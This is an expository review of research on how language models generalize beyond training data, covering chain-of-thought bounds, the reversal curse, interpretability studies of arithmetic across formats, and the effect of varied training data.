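Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought works only to the extent that the test problems resemble the training problems, whatever the model's size or design. They support this with a theorem.

Suppose the loss on a problem, a number that measures how bad the reply is, always lies between 0 and B. Let n be the number of training examples. Let Δ be the total variation distance between the training problems and the test problems, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of problems. It is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when they never produce the same problem. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

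expected test loss ≤ average training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The last term accounts for luck in drawing the training examples, and it shrinks as n grows. The middle term accounts for the difference between training and test. The loss can't exceed B, and once Δ reaches one half, the middle term alone equals B. From that point on, the inequality is still correct, but it holds for every model, good or bad, so we learn nothing about a particular model from it.

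Because the loss is never negative, we can tighten the bound by replacing 2BΔ with BΔ. Suppose that 30% of the test problems come in a format absent from training, the rest come from the training source, and the model makes no errors in training. Ignoring sampling error, the tighter bound on the error rate is 30%. This is the worst case, in which the model fails every problem in the new format.

If the whole test is in a format that never occurred in training, Δ is 1 and even the tighter version of the bound is vacuous, so it can't be used to predict which new formats will transfer. In DataAlchemy's own results, a model trained only on F1F2 got every answer right on F2F1, but a model trained on the other three combinations got almost every answer wrong on F2F2. Both tests are at distance 1 from their training sets.

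A separate measure in the paper could at least rank formats. It compares the numerical representation of a test prompt with those of the training prompts and takes the closest match. But the theorem is about total variation distance, which Zhao and colleagues only assume rises with this measure. A prompt that never occurred in training counts fully towards that distance, however similar it is to one that did. Their second theorem is that success falls exponentially as a task gets more novel. They prove this by assuming that each new element multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below 1, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion.

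Accuracy can be higher when the test set differs more from the training set. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) compares the two sets by how often individual pieces occur in each, and by how often combinations of pieces do. Accuracy rose with both differences, although earlier work had assumed that larger differences make the test harder. It rose because the larger differences came from more diverse training data.

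### Coverage of what?

A weaker claim, that training coverage sets the limit, fits the evidence much better. A model may learn any rule that works on its training data, including one that fails elsewhere. On this reading, the result depends on whether the training data varies enough to make the wrong rules fail.

Training on only two operations does little to make a model learn composition. To test F2F2, a researcher has to leave it out of training, and then the only operation that ever follows F2 in the training problems is F1. A model can rely on that pattern instead of learning to compose the operations. With five operations this shortcut would no longer work, because each operation would still come before several others after one combination was left out.

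In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), models trained on 30 to 100 combinations of functions, with the steps written out, solved 3,125 unseen combinations almost perfectly. A hundred is only about 3% of 3,125, whereas the DataAlchemy model had seen three of the four possible combinations and failed on the fourth. So the share of combinations seen in training can't be what decides the outcome. Models trained only on single functions could not combine them, so a model needed to see some combinations before it could produce others. The variety of combinations also seems to matter for image generators. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that the number of distinct combinations of visual properties in training mattered more than the number of images.

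The effect of variation is clearest in work that trains the same kind of model on narrow data and then on varied data. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Valle and Reid, 2026) uses models of about a million parameters and strings of nested brackets. In one task, the answer is the series of opening brackets that leads to the most deeply nested pair. For `([]{()})`, the answer is `({(`. The model can write out steps, each deleting a part of the string that can't belong to the answer. Here it would delete `[]`, leaving `({()})`.

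Without written steps, a model trained only on strings of 32 bracket pairs nested 16 deep got 99.8% of new strings of that kind right. It averaged 34.9% on strings of other lengths and 0.0% on strings of other depths. On a second task, with a different answer to extract, the corresponding scores were 99.7%, 62.6% and 0.0%. The answer to the first task has one bracket for each level of nesting, so a model trained only on depth 16 never has to write an answer of any other length, which probably explains the zeros. DataAlchemy models did something similar when they returned four letters for a five-letter string.

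Depth is a property of the problem and not of its format, so these results bear on format only by analogy. They do show how much the training data can change. Valle and Reid next trained on a range of depths and held some back:

| Depths held back | Accuracy without written steps | Accuracy with written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the range | 80.5% | 98.0% |
| Deepest | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| Shallowest | 39.6% | 21.6% |

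The models could handle depths missing from the middle of their training range, and writing out the steps helped. When Valle and Reid replaced the steps with dots, accuracy on these middle depths fell to 4.3%, so the benefit came from the content of the steps and not from the extra space. Going outside the training range was much harder. On the shallowest strings, writing out the steps lowered accuracy, probably because such strings need more deletions than any string in training. These results contradict the idea that chain of thought is useless outside the training data, but they support the view that how far it generalizes depends on what that data covered.

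Valle and Reid also trained one model on both tasks, so that strings held back in one task still appeared in the other. They hoped this would help the model with the held-back strings, but it didn't. Familiarity with an input apparently doesn't carry over from one task to another, at least in models this small.

### Facts learned in one order

How training data is presented also limits what large pretrained models can recall. The best-known case is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people. Some sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Others put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given a description and asked for the name, the model was right 96.7% of the time if the training sentence had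 put the description first, and never if it had put the name first.

The test questions are of the same kind in both cases, so the difference comes from how the training sentences were written. When a question reversed the training order, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. Adding other facts in both orders didn't help, and neither did a larger dataset or different training settings. Models can reverse a sentence when it is in the prompt, but they don't do this with facts they learned in training.

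The likely cause is next-token training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a sentence of the form "A is B" trains the model to predict B from a preceding A. It doesn't train the model to predict A from B.

Berglund and colleagues looked for the same effect in real facts. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in training, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. Base versions of Llama-1, which were not trained to avoid such questions, were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

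Later work has shown that the result depends on the type of answer. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, repeated the experiment with open questions and with four-option multiple choice. For LLaMA3-8B, given a description and asked for the name, the scores were:

| Order in the training sentence | Open question (overlap with the correct answer) | Multiple choice (accuracy) |
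|---|---|---|
| Name first | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | 86.1% | 31.4% |

The first row means the model can use a fact in reverse if it sees the candidate names. The second row is odder, because the model can produce the name on its own but does little better than guessing when it has to pick that name from a list.

Lin and colleagues think that models start from names when recalling a fact. When they asked four models to write down the relevant fact before choosing an answer, the models usually began with a name, even though the question gave the description. A model that starts from a name can retrieve the fact only if the training sentence also started with the name. One model attached the description to the wrong person on the list and chose him. A model can therefore retrieve a fact in one answer format but not in another, depending on how the training text stated it.

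Changing the training data can reduce the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, used no reversed facts. They instead added sentences that seem to carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and a model with a billion parameters went from almost no success on reversed questions to about 50%. This is a counterexample to the claim that a model can recall facts only in the orders it has seen, but it may be weaker than it looks, because another of their examples, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", trains the model to produce "Alice" after the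 word "wife".

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied a different remedy, training the model to restore hidden parts of a sentence. On the invented celebrities, this raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 45.0% for Gemma-3 4B and 86.4% for BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions. Accuracy went back to 0% if the training never hid the name that came first in the sentence, so the model has to practise producing that name. Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were about as far apart as those of separate facts. They found no consistent linear step from one to the other, although a more complicated connection could exist. The remedy seems to make the model store the same fact separately in each direction.

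## Is the ability missing, or is it not reached?

A model with the reversal curse can have a fact in one direction and lack it in the other. The same could be true of a procedure such as addition. A model that solves 44 + 22 in digits but fails on "cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós" may have learned to add only digits, in which case the ability to add in Spanish is missing. Or it may have a general procedure for adding that the Spanish words don't activate, in which case the ability is present but the model doesn't reach it.

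The obvious test is to rewrite a failed problem in a familiar form. A model that has the ability but didn't reach it should then succeed, while one that lacks the mathematics should fail again. But success doesn't show that the model uses the same procedure for both formats, because a model with a separate addition procedure for each would also succeed when the problem was written in digits. So researchers also look inside the model, to see whether it uses the same units for both formats and whether copying activity from a solved version into a failed one can correct the answer.

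### Rewriting failed problems

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, tried the rewriting test on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four sets of arithmetic word problems. It works as follows:

1. The model answers every question, and the researchers collect the ones it gets wrong.
2. A parser works out the grammatical structure of each question, meaning which word depends on which.
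3. For each failed question, a program finds the solved question with the most similar structure.
4. LLaMA-3 8B rewrites the failed question to match that structure while keeping its meaning.
5. The original model tries the rewritten question.

In one example, "If he spent 47 bucks on a new game" became "He spends 47 dollars on a new game", and the question that followed became a separate sentence. Accuracy before and after the rewriting was:

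| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | MultiArith | ASDiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 37.8% → 46.0% | 61.7% → 68.9% | 77.6% → 82.4% | 59.6% → 68.7% |
| Granite-7B | 24.0% → 35.7% | 44.4% → 56.3% | 50.0% → 65.5% | 64.1% → 73.8% |
| LLaMA-8B | 75.4% → 83.3% | 79.9% → 83.9% | 94.8% → 98.3% | 81.4% → 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% → 59.7% | 63.3% → 71.6% | 70.7% → 85.2% | 47.3% → 59.4% |
| Qwen-7B | 84.5% → 88.9% | 92.4% → 93.9% | 97.1% → 97.6% | 91.8% → 93.6% |

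Williamson and colleagues conclude that many errors come from unfamiliar phrasing and not from a lack of mathematical competence. After the questions were reworded, models solved a median of about 22% of those they had previously failed, across the 20 combinations of model and test. Most failures therefore remained, although Mistral solved half of the MultiArith questions it had previously failed.

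Even 22% probably overestimates what familiar structure contributes. The researchers rewrote only failed questions, so the scores could only rise, and any change of wording gives the model another try. One successful rewrite only shortened "each book costing him the same amount of money" to "each costing the same amount". The researchers didn't compare their rewrites with ordinary rewording, or rewrite solved questions to see how many the model would then get wrong.

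*RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison. It uses sets of 100 problems, each built around a recurring failure, with five sets for Qwen3-8B and five for Llama-3.1-8B. Another model then reworded the problems, without aiming for a familiar structure. Average accuracy rose from 1.8% to 9.8% for Qwen and from 19.6% to 28.6% for Llama. Accuracy on one set rose from 2% to 28%, while on another it fell from 24% to 15%. The models and problems differ from those in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, so we can't subtract one gain from the other. But ordinary rewording can fix some failures when the problems target a model's weaknesses.

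Williamson and colleagues also found that, for all five models, the GSM8K questions a model failed had higher grammatical complexity than the ones it solved. But their complexity score includes a count of the nouns, names, numbers and verbs in the question, so longer questions score higher. Longer questions also often need more steps, so the comparison doesn't separate hard grammar from hard mathematics.

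The opposite experiment starts from familiar wording and moves away from it. *Lost in Reordering* (Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues, 2026) shuffled groups of words within each sentence of the GSM8K test in Hindi and Malayalam, whose word order is fairly free. All six models lost accuracy. When asked for step-by-step reasoning in Hindi without worked examples, Gemma-2-9B fell from 76.3% to 61.8% and GPT-OSS-20B from 84.0% to 73.6%. The models often attached a quantity to the wrong person or thing, which suggests that they were misreading the question rather than losing the ability to calculate.

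Some shuffled sentences may also have lost their meaning. Nhayakkat and colleagues checked for this with programs that score how similar two texts are. For Malayalam, one program gave 99.6% to their careful shuffle and 99.1% to a completely random one, so its score would barely drop if a sentence lost its meaning.

### How attribution patching works

To find out whether two formats use the same procedure, de Varda and colleagues first need to find the units that produce a model's answer. They examine the MLP units, which make up the part of each layer that processes every position in the text separately. They score these units at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. The method compares each problem with a version in which plus and minus have changed places, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22:

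1. The model reads "44 + 22 =" and answers, say, 66. It then reads "44 − 22 =" and answers 22.
2. A preference score measures how much more probable the first answer is than the second after any prompt z:

   m(z) = log P(66 | z) − log P(22 | z)

3. The score is high on the plus prompt and low on the minus prompt. To make problems comparable, the researchers rescale it to 0 on the minus prompt and 1 on the plus prompt:

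   M(z) = (m(z) − m(minus)) / (m(plus) − m(minus))

4. In activation patching, the model reads the minus prompt again, but the researchers overwrite the activation of one unit (the number it outputs) with its value from the plus prompt. If M rises from 0 to 0.01, this unit alone produces 1% of the shift from 22 to 66.
5. Activation patching needs a separate run for every unit, and a model can have hundreds of thousands. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

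   attribution = (activation on plus − activation on minus) × slope of M

The slope is how fast M changes as the unit's activation changes, and one backward pass computes it for every unit. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.9 on the plus prompt and 0.4 on the minus prompt, and its slope is 0.02. Its attribution is (0.9 − 0.4) × 0.02 = 0.01. This is an approximation because it assumes the slope is constant between 0.4 and 0.9.

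The method uses the model's own answers, even when they are wrong. If a model answers the two Spanish versions with 68 and 20, the score compares 68 with 20. Using the correct answers would pick out units that could favour a correct answer such as 66, whether or not the model relies on those units. The researchers leave out problems where the model gives the same answer to both versions, since there is no preference to explain.

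### Digits and number words

De Varda and colleagues applied this to 13 base models, which are trained only to predict the next token, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each of the 2,000 problems had two or three numbers, each two or three digits long, joined by plus or minus. Each prompt contained one worked example in the same format. The researchers averaged the attributions over all problems in a format and took the top 1% of units as that format's circuit.

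They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units in both divided by the number in either:

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 |

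These overlaps are small but far above chance. If each circuit has 1,000 units, an overlap of 0.145 means two circuits share about 253 units. The Spanish and Italian figures correspond to about 145 and 129 shared units, while two random selections would share about 10. So the models use some of the same units for digits and words, but most of each circuit is specific to its format.

Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit were also more accurate in English. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The Spanish correlation is weaker, and the Italian one isn't statistically significant. The 13 models also come from only six families, so they aren't fully independent. A model trained on more text with English number words might have both higher accuracy and a larger overlap, without one causing the other.

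The problem-level results are stronger evidence because they compare problems within the same model and format. For each problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the attributions of the units in the digit circuit to measure how much the circuit contributed to the answer. The contribution was significantly higher on correctly solved problems for 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. Among those models, the median correlation with correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. These moderate correlations leave most of the variation between problems unexplained.

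The researchers then replaced the approximation with real activation patching, overwriting the whole digit circuit at once and measuring how far the model's preference shifted. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the shift was larger on problems the model solved than on problems it failed. Random sets of units predicted correctness much less well. This confirms that the digit circuit influences answers to problems in words. It doesn't show that more activity in the circuit would turn a wrong answer into a right one, because the experiment didn't try to repair any failures.

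Two further tests on Llama-3.1-8B help show what the circuit represents. A circuit found on digit problems that the model got wrong barely predicted success in words, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.11. So using the units that are usually active when the model reads digits isn't enough for success. On problems chosen so that accuracy was 80% in every format, the circuit for any format predicted success in any other, and even the Italian circuit predicted which digit problems the model would solve. This fits the idea of a common arithmetic procedure that different formats activate to different degrees.

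Other signals can also predict failure. One is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activity. Another is answer entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit explained at least as much of the variation in correctness as either of the two probes tested, but these were trained only on digit problems, and probes trained on number words might do better. Entropy explained slightly more than the circuit in English (11.9% against 11.0%) and much more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%). Entropy is therefore the better signal of when to distrust an answer, though the circuit offers a clue to why the model fails.

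### Why using the circuit isn't enough

The model almost always fails when the digit circuit contributes little to the answer. A large contribution makes success more likely but still uncertain, so De Varda and colleagues conclude that they can predict failure more confidently than success.

The circuit can be active and the answer still wrong, because reading and adding are separate skills. A model could misread "cuarenta y cuatro" as 45 and then add 45 and 22 correctly. It might also add correctly but write the wrong number word.

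Low scores explain part of the asymmetry, though. The median model fails on 93% of the Italian problems, so predicting failure there is easy with or without the circuit. The asymmetry is more informative in English, where the median model solves more than a third of the problems.

The models in this experiment had to answer at once, without first converting the words into digits, so the results may not apply to reasoning models. Researchers have worked out the procedure that units carry out in small models trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), but not in these 13 models, where two formats could use the same unit for different purposes.

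### Copying activity from a solved version into a failed one

If the model has a shared procedure that the new format fails to activate properly, then supplying the right activity should correct the answer. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this on three Llama-3 base models (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, 2026). They presented the same arithmetic as symbols, Python code and a word problem, and identified the units that mattered most in all three formats.

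Models sometimes did better on word problems or code than on bare symbols. Llama-3.2-1B got 21.0% of multiplications right as symbols, 48.2% as word problems and 73.3% as code. The researchers therefore had many problems that a model could solve as code but not as symbols. For each one, they copied the activations of the shared units from the solved version into the failed version, at the last position of the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, this corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random units corrected almost no failures.

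Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from a shared circuit in the wrong state rather than from separate circuits for each format. But the copied activations may simply contain the answer. The researchers copied activations from layer 16 onwards, and a simple classifier can already read the answer from the model's activations at layer 19. If the solved version has computed 66 by then, copying its activations may just insert 66 into the failed version. This would still show that the formats represent their answers in the same way, but not that the failed version had read the numbers correctly or was close to adding them.

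The obvious check is to copy activity from a sum with different numbers. If the copied activity contains the answer, the model should give the answer to the sum it was copied from. Naganna and colleagues include this condition in their design, but when they discuss the results, they compare the matched copies only with random units.

They also classified the shared units by the patterns they respond to, such as numbers in a certain range or results with a certain remainder. On average, 30.6% of the units had exactly the same classification in all three formats, and many of the others had similar ones. So a shared unit often has a related function in another format, though not always the same one.

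### Small changes to word problems

Han and colleagues used patching on longer problems. In *Fragile Reasoning*, they made 677 pairs from GSM8K by changing either the characters' names or the way numbers were written, for example by turning "$5" into "5 dollars". They gave the pairs to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Model | Flip rate, all pairs | Names changed | Numbers rewritten | Failures corrected by patching |
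|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

These flip rates are surprisingly high for such small changes, but they leave out answers that went from wrong to right, so the net loss of accuracy could be much smaller. A test in Arabic suggests how much the two measures can differ. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, places, currencies and numerals in 250 translated problems with local ones. Qwen2.5-7B lost only 2 points on average, from 65.8% to 63.8%. GPT-5.4 scored 89.1% before and 89.7% after, but it didn't fail on the same questions each time.

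Han and colleagues don't report the models' accuracy on the original problems either. Mistral flipped on 63.1% of the pairs with rewritten numbers, so it must have solved at least that share of the originals. Williamson and colleagues measured 48.3% accuracy on all of GSM8K for a Mistral model of the same size. A different version of the model, a different prompt or an easier selection of problems could explain the difference. The scoring program may also have rejected some correct answers after the change, as Atta-Duncan's first scorer did.

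To locate the failures, the researchers used 60 flipped problems per model. At each layer, they copied the model's internal state from the solved version into the failed version at the positions where the two differed. They conclude that Llama's failures are localized, since doing this at a specific layer often restored the correct answer, and that Mistral's and Qwen's failures are spread across many parts of the network.

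The scores of 3 and 0 may reflect a problem with the method as much as a difference between models. Patching at the first layer restores the original wording almost before the model has begun to process it, so it should recover many correct answers in any model. If it doesn't, the patch may be misaligned, because "5 dollars" can take up a different number of tokens from "$5", which would shift every token after it.

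A second experiment adds to this doubt. Han and colleagues switched off one part of one layer at a time, without copying anything from the solved version. Removing the attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, corrected 27 of Mistral's 60 failures. Removing the MLP part corrected 29 of Qwen's. A problem counted as corrected if the removal worked at any layer, which gave the model about 30 chances at each problem. Removing a part can't supply information from the original wording, yet it worked far better than copying the right state. Many of these answers may have been so close to changing that almost any disturbance could change them. The researchers report no comparison with random disturbances, which would show how often this happens.

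They then tried to repair the models. One method added a fixed correction to the internal state, equal to the average difference between the states for the original and changed versions. Another fine-tuned a few selected layers. At best, the repairs corrected 12.2% of failures in Llama (27 of 222), 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. If every change of wording shifted the internal state in roughly the same direction, a fixed correction should have undone most of the failures, so the changes seem to affect different problems in different ways.

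### Switching off units that cause errors

*RESCUE* starts from the idea that some units cause a failure, so the model might succeed without them. Liu, Yu and colleagues froze the model's parameters and searched for a small set of MLP units to switch off. They rewarded the search for correcting failed problems and penalised it for making the model fail problems it had previously solved. For the ten sets of similar failures, switching off less than 1% of the units was enough.

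They also tested these repairs on the reworded problems, keeping the same units switched off without a new search. Averaged over five sets per model, accuracy was:

| Model | Original wording | Original, units off | Reworded | Reworded, units off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.8% | 89.0% | 9.8% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 94.2% | 28.6% | 74.8% |

Turning off the same units still raised accuracy on every reworded set, by 8 to 23 points for Qwen and 18 to 66 points for Llama. Liu, Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the units belong to the faulty reasoning and not to one particular wording. That fits Llama fairly well, but in Qwen most of the improvement disappeared when the wording changed. When the researchers repeated the search on two of Qwen's reworded sets, accuracy reached 95% on both, compared with 42% and 25% using the original units, so which units have to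 be off evidently depends on the wording too.

The experiment also makes transfer easier than it would be in practice. The reworded problems kept the same numbers and answers, and the search had used four-fifths of the original problems, so some of the gain could come from fitting those particular answers. Choosing which units to switch off is a kind of training, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the model could have solved the problem all along. The researchers also repaired models by retraining the selected units, which raised Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K from 80% to 91%, but they didn't test the retrained models on the reworded sets.

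### One mechanism or several?

Much of the evidence fits an account in which the formats share a late stage that works out or expresses the result, and many failures arise earlier, while the model is turning the text into numbers and operations. This would explain why copying late activity between formats works so well, and why a model can use its digit circuit and still get the wrong answer. It also fits *Lost in Reordering*, where Nhayakkat and colleagues found that patching the middle layers of Gemma-2-9B did most to restore the correct answers, and that the model typically erred by attaching a quantity to the wrong thing.

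*RESCUE* is harder to explain if the only problem is that the right units stay inactive, because switching off other units shouldn't help in that case. It could help if two procedures compete and the model usually uses the wrong one, for example because the wording resembles a different kind of problem. The model would still be failing to reach an ability it has, but because of interference rather than a missing connection.

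The results also depend on the model family. Patching corrected most of Llama's failures in *Fragile Reasoning* but none of Qwen's. In *RESCUE*, the same repair carried over to new wording about three times as well in Llama as in Qwen. Naganna and colleagues tested only Llama models, so their 97% may not hold for other families. De Varda and colleagues found evidence for partly shared circuits in six families, but that evidence is more indirect.

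For short sums, the ability to add is unlikely to be missing entirely. Models solve these sums in digits and use some of the same units when the sums are written in words. They often lack a reliable way to get from the words to the addition. A model may have to learn that step too, so the distinction between "missing" and "not reached" is less clear than it first seemed. For longer word problems the evidence is weaker, since some failures may be random and most persist when the problem is rewritten in a familiar form.

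A more decisive experiment would copy activity at an early layer, after the model has read the numbers but before it has begun to add them. If copying only the representations of 44 and 22 from the digit version made the model answer 66 in the Spanish version, we would know that it could already add but had failed to read the numbers in Spanish.

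## Does more varied training remove the limit?

If a model can add but can't reliably get from Spanish words to the addition, the obvious remedy is to train it on problems in many formats. The model might then learn to separate a problem from its presentation, which should also help with formats it has never seen, or it might learn each training format as a separate case and gain nothing on new ones. To find out which happened, researchers have to test a format they left out of training, and few do.

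### One question in four formats

Liu and colleagues started from 80,694 multiple-choice questions in six English and Chinese benchmarks. Many such questions make no sense without their options (for example, "Which of the following is false?"), and 11,842 remained after screening and quality checks. Each remaining question appears in four formats (multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open question), with three paraphrases per format. The researchers set aside 2,366 questions for testing before any rewriting, so no version of a test question appears in the training data.

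They then applied supervised fine-tuning to GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, using four different training sets:

- Full: every training question in all four formats.
- Random 30%: a random 30% of the questions in all four formats, the rest only as multiple choice.
- Targeted 30%: the same, but with the 30% on which the untuned model's accuracy varied most between formats.
- Multiple choice only: no other formats, with questions repeated until the set was as large as the two 30% sets.

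| Training | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill-in | Open | Any-format rate | All-format rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 76.7% | 12.08% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 81.6% | 12.09% |
| Random 30% | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% | 90.4% | 16.95% |
| Targeted 30% | 51.1% | 73.9% | 28.4% | 30.7% | 90.2% | 17.75% |
| Full | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 92.2% | 19.61% |

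The middle three rows show the effect of variety apart from that of quantity, because those training sets are the same size. Multiple-choice training improved multiple-choice scores but didn't change the all-format rate. Mixing in other formats raised the all-format rate by about five points. The two effects can't be separated for the full set, because it is about twice as large as the 30% sets and has no multiple-choice control of the same size.

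The control is also imperfect because it reached its size by repeating questions, while the mixed sets contained new text. Fresh multiple-choice paraphrases would have made a fairer comparison, though there is little reason to expect them to help with open questions when the existing ones didn't help at all.

Expanding only a random 10% of the training questions, about 950 of them, raised the all-format rate to 16.15%, achieving more than half the gain from expanding them all. The DataAlchemy models also recovered quickly with a few examples of a new operation. The test questions were new, so the training can't have supplied their answers. It presumably taught the model to use what it already knew in these four formats.

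Llama-3.1-8B showed much the same pattern. Its all-format rate rose from 6.69% to 13.44% with full training and to 13.02% with the random 30%, but only to 6.80% with multiple choice alone. At 30%, targeting the format-sensitive questions did worse than random selection for Llama, although it had helped GLM4-9B slightly.

### How much of the limit remains

After full training, GLM4-9B still failed 80.4% of the test questions in at least one format. It failed some of these in every format, but it solved 72.6% of all questions in some formats and not in others, up from 64.6% before training. This share grew because the share of questions solved in at least one format rose by more than the share solved in every format. Part of the increase may be due to lucky guessing, since true/false scores improved most.

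The all-format rate can't exceed the score in the hardest format, fill-in-the-blank. Of the questions GLM4-9B solved in that format, it solved 49% in all four formats before training and 60% after. A little over half of the rise in the all-format rate comes from solving more fill-in-the-blank questions, and the rest comes from more often solving the same questions in the other three formats.

A larger model helped more than varied training did. The untuned GLM4-32B had an all-format rate of 25.99%, well above the fully trained 9B model's, and full training raised it to 31.11%. The trained 32B model still failed at least one format of more than two-thirds of the questions.

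All four test formats were also training formats, so these gains don't show that variety helps with a new format. Liu and colleagues also tested on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but its questions were again multiple-choice, true/false or open. Full training raised those scores by at most 1.2 points.

The closest test of an untrained format is the multiple-choice control, which the researchers trained only on multiple-choice questions and tested on three other formats. It gained one point on true/false, did not change on open questions, and lost two points on fill-in-the-blank. Because the control was trained on a single format, it can't show whether more varied training helps on a new one. The missing experiment is to train on three formats and test on the fourth.

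*SATQuest* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on logic problems in mathematical notation, then tested it on the same kind of problem told as a story or written in DIMACS, a machine-readable notation. The model barely improved in either of these formats. After training, it produced long, faulty reasoning on the DIMACS problems, apparently in a style it had learned from the mathematical version.

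*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) took mathematics problems that a model couldn't solve as open questions, rewrote them as multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions, and fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to these easier versions. It reports that the model then did better on the original open questions. But the problems and answers were the same, so the model could have remembered some of the answers. The fine-tuned models held up fairly well on MATH500, a separate set of problems that checks for this, though that is weaker evidence than an improvement would be. Open questions are also a very familiar format for mathematics, and transfer to a familiar format may be easier than transfer away from one.

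### Facts stated in several ways

Fine-tuning on other questions can only change how a model uses knowledge it already has. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) varied the text from which the model learns its facts. They used 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. A biography gives these facts in six sentences, such as "She had a professional role at Meta Platforms."

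The researchers trained small models from scratch on the biographies. They then fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") and tested it on questions about the other half. A model trained on one biography per person predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies with over 99% accuracy, but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes over the data, so neither a small model nor too little repetition explains the failure.

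Variety was much more effective:

| Biographies per person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| Five, same wording, sentences shuffled | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them. That fits the reversal curse, where paraphrases that all kept the same order didn't help.

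To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to identify the facts from the model's internal activity as it read a biography. After training on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text named it, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently tied the employer to everything that came before it (someone born on this date, in this city, with this degree, works at Meta) rather than to the person. A question contains only the name, so those cues are missing. The model did better on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, but still answered only 33% of those questions correctly. After training on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could identify all six facts almost perfectly before the text stated any of them.

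Training a model to fill in hidden words had helped with reversed questions about invented celebrities, but it was not a reliable alternative here. A model trained that way could answer questions about birth dates and fields of study but mostly failed on the other facts. For a city such as "Bellevue, WA", it had learned to predict the city name and the state from each other instead of from the person's name.

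Varying some people's biographies can improve a model's answers about people whose biographies never varied. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, the "celebrities", with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The model hadn't seen the original people's facts in any new form, so the improvement can't have come only from covering more cases of them. It seems to have learned a better way of storing facts in general, by attaching them to names. But when the researchers replaced the celebrity biographies with WikiBook, a general text collection, the model still struggled to answer the questions.

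The timing of the questions also mattered. When training mixed them with the biographies from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half of the people, even with only one biography per person. So varied biographies aren't strictly necessary if training includes questions early on.

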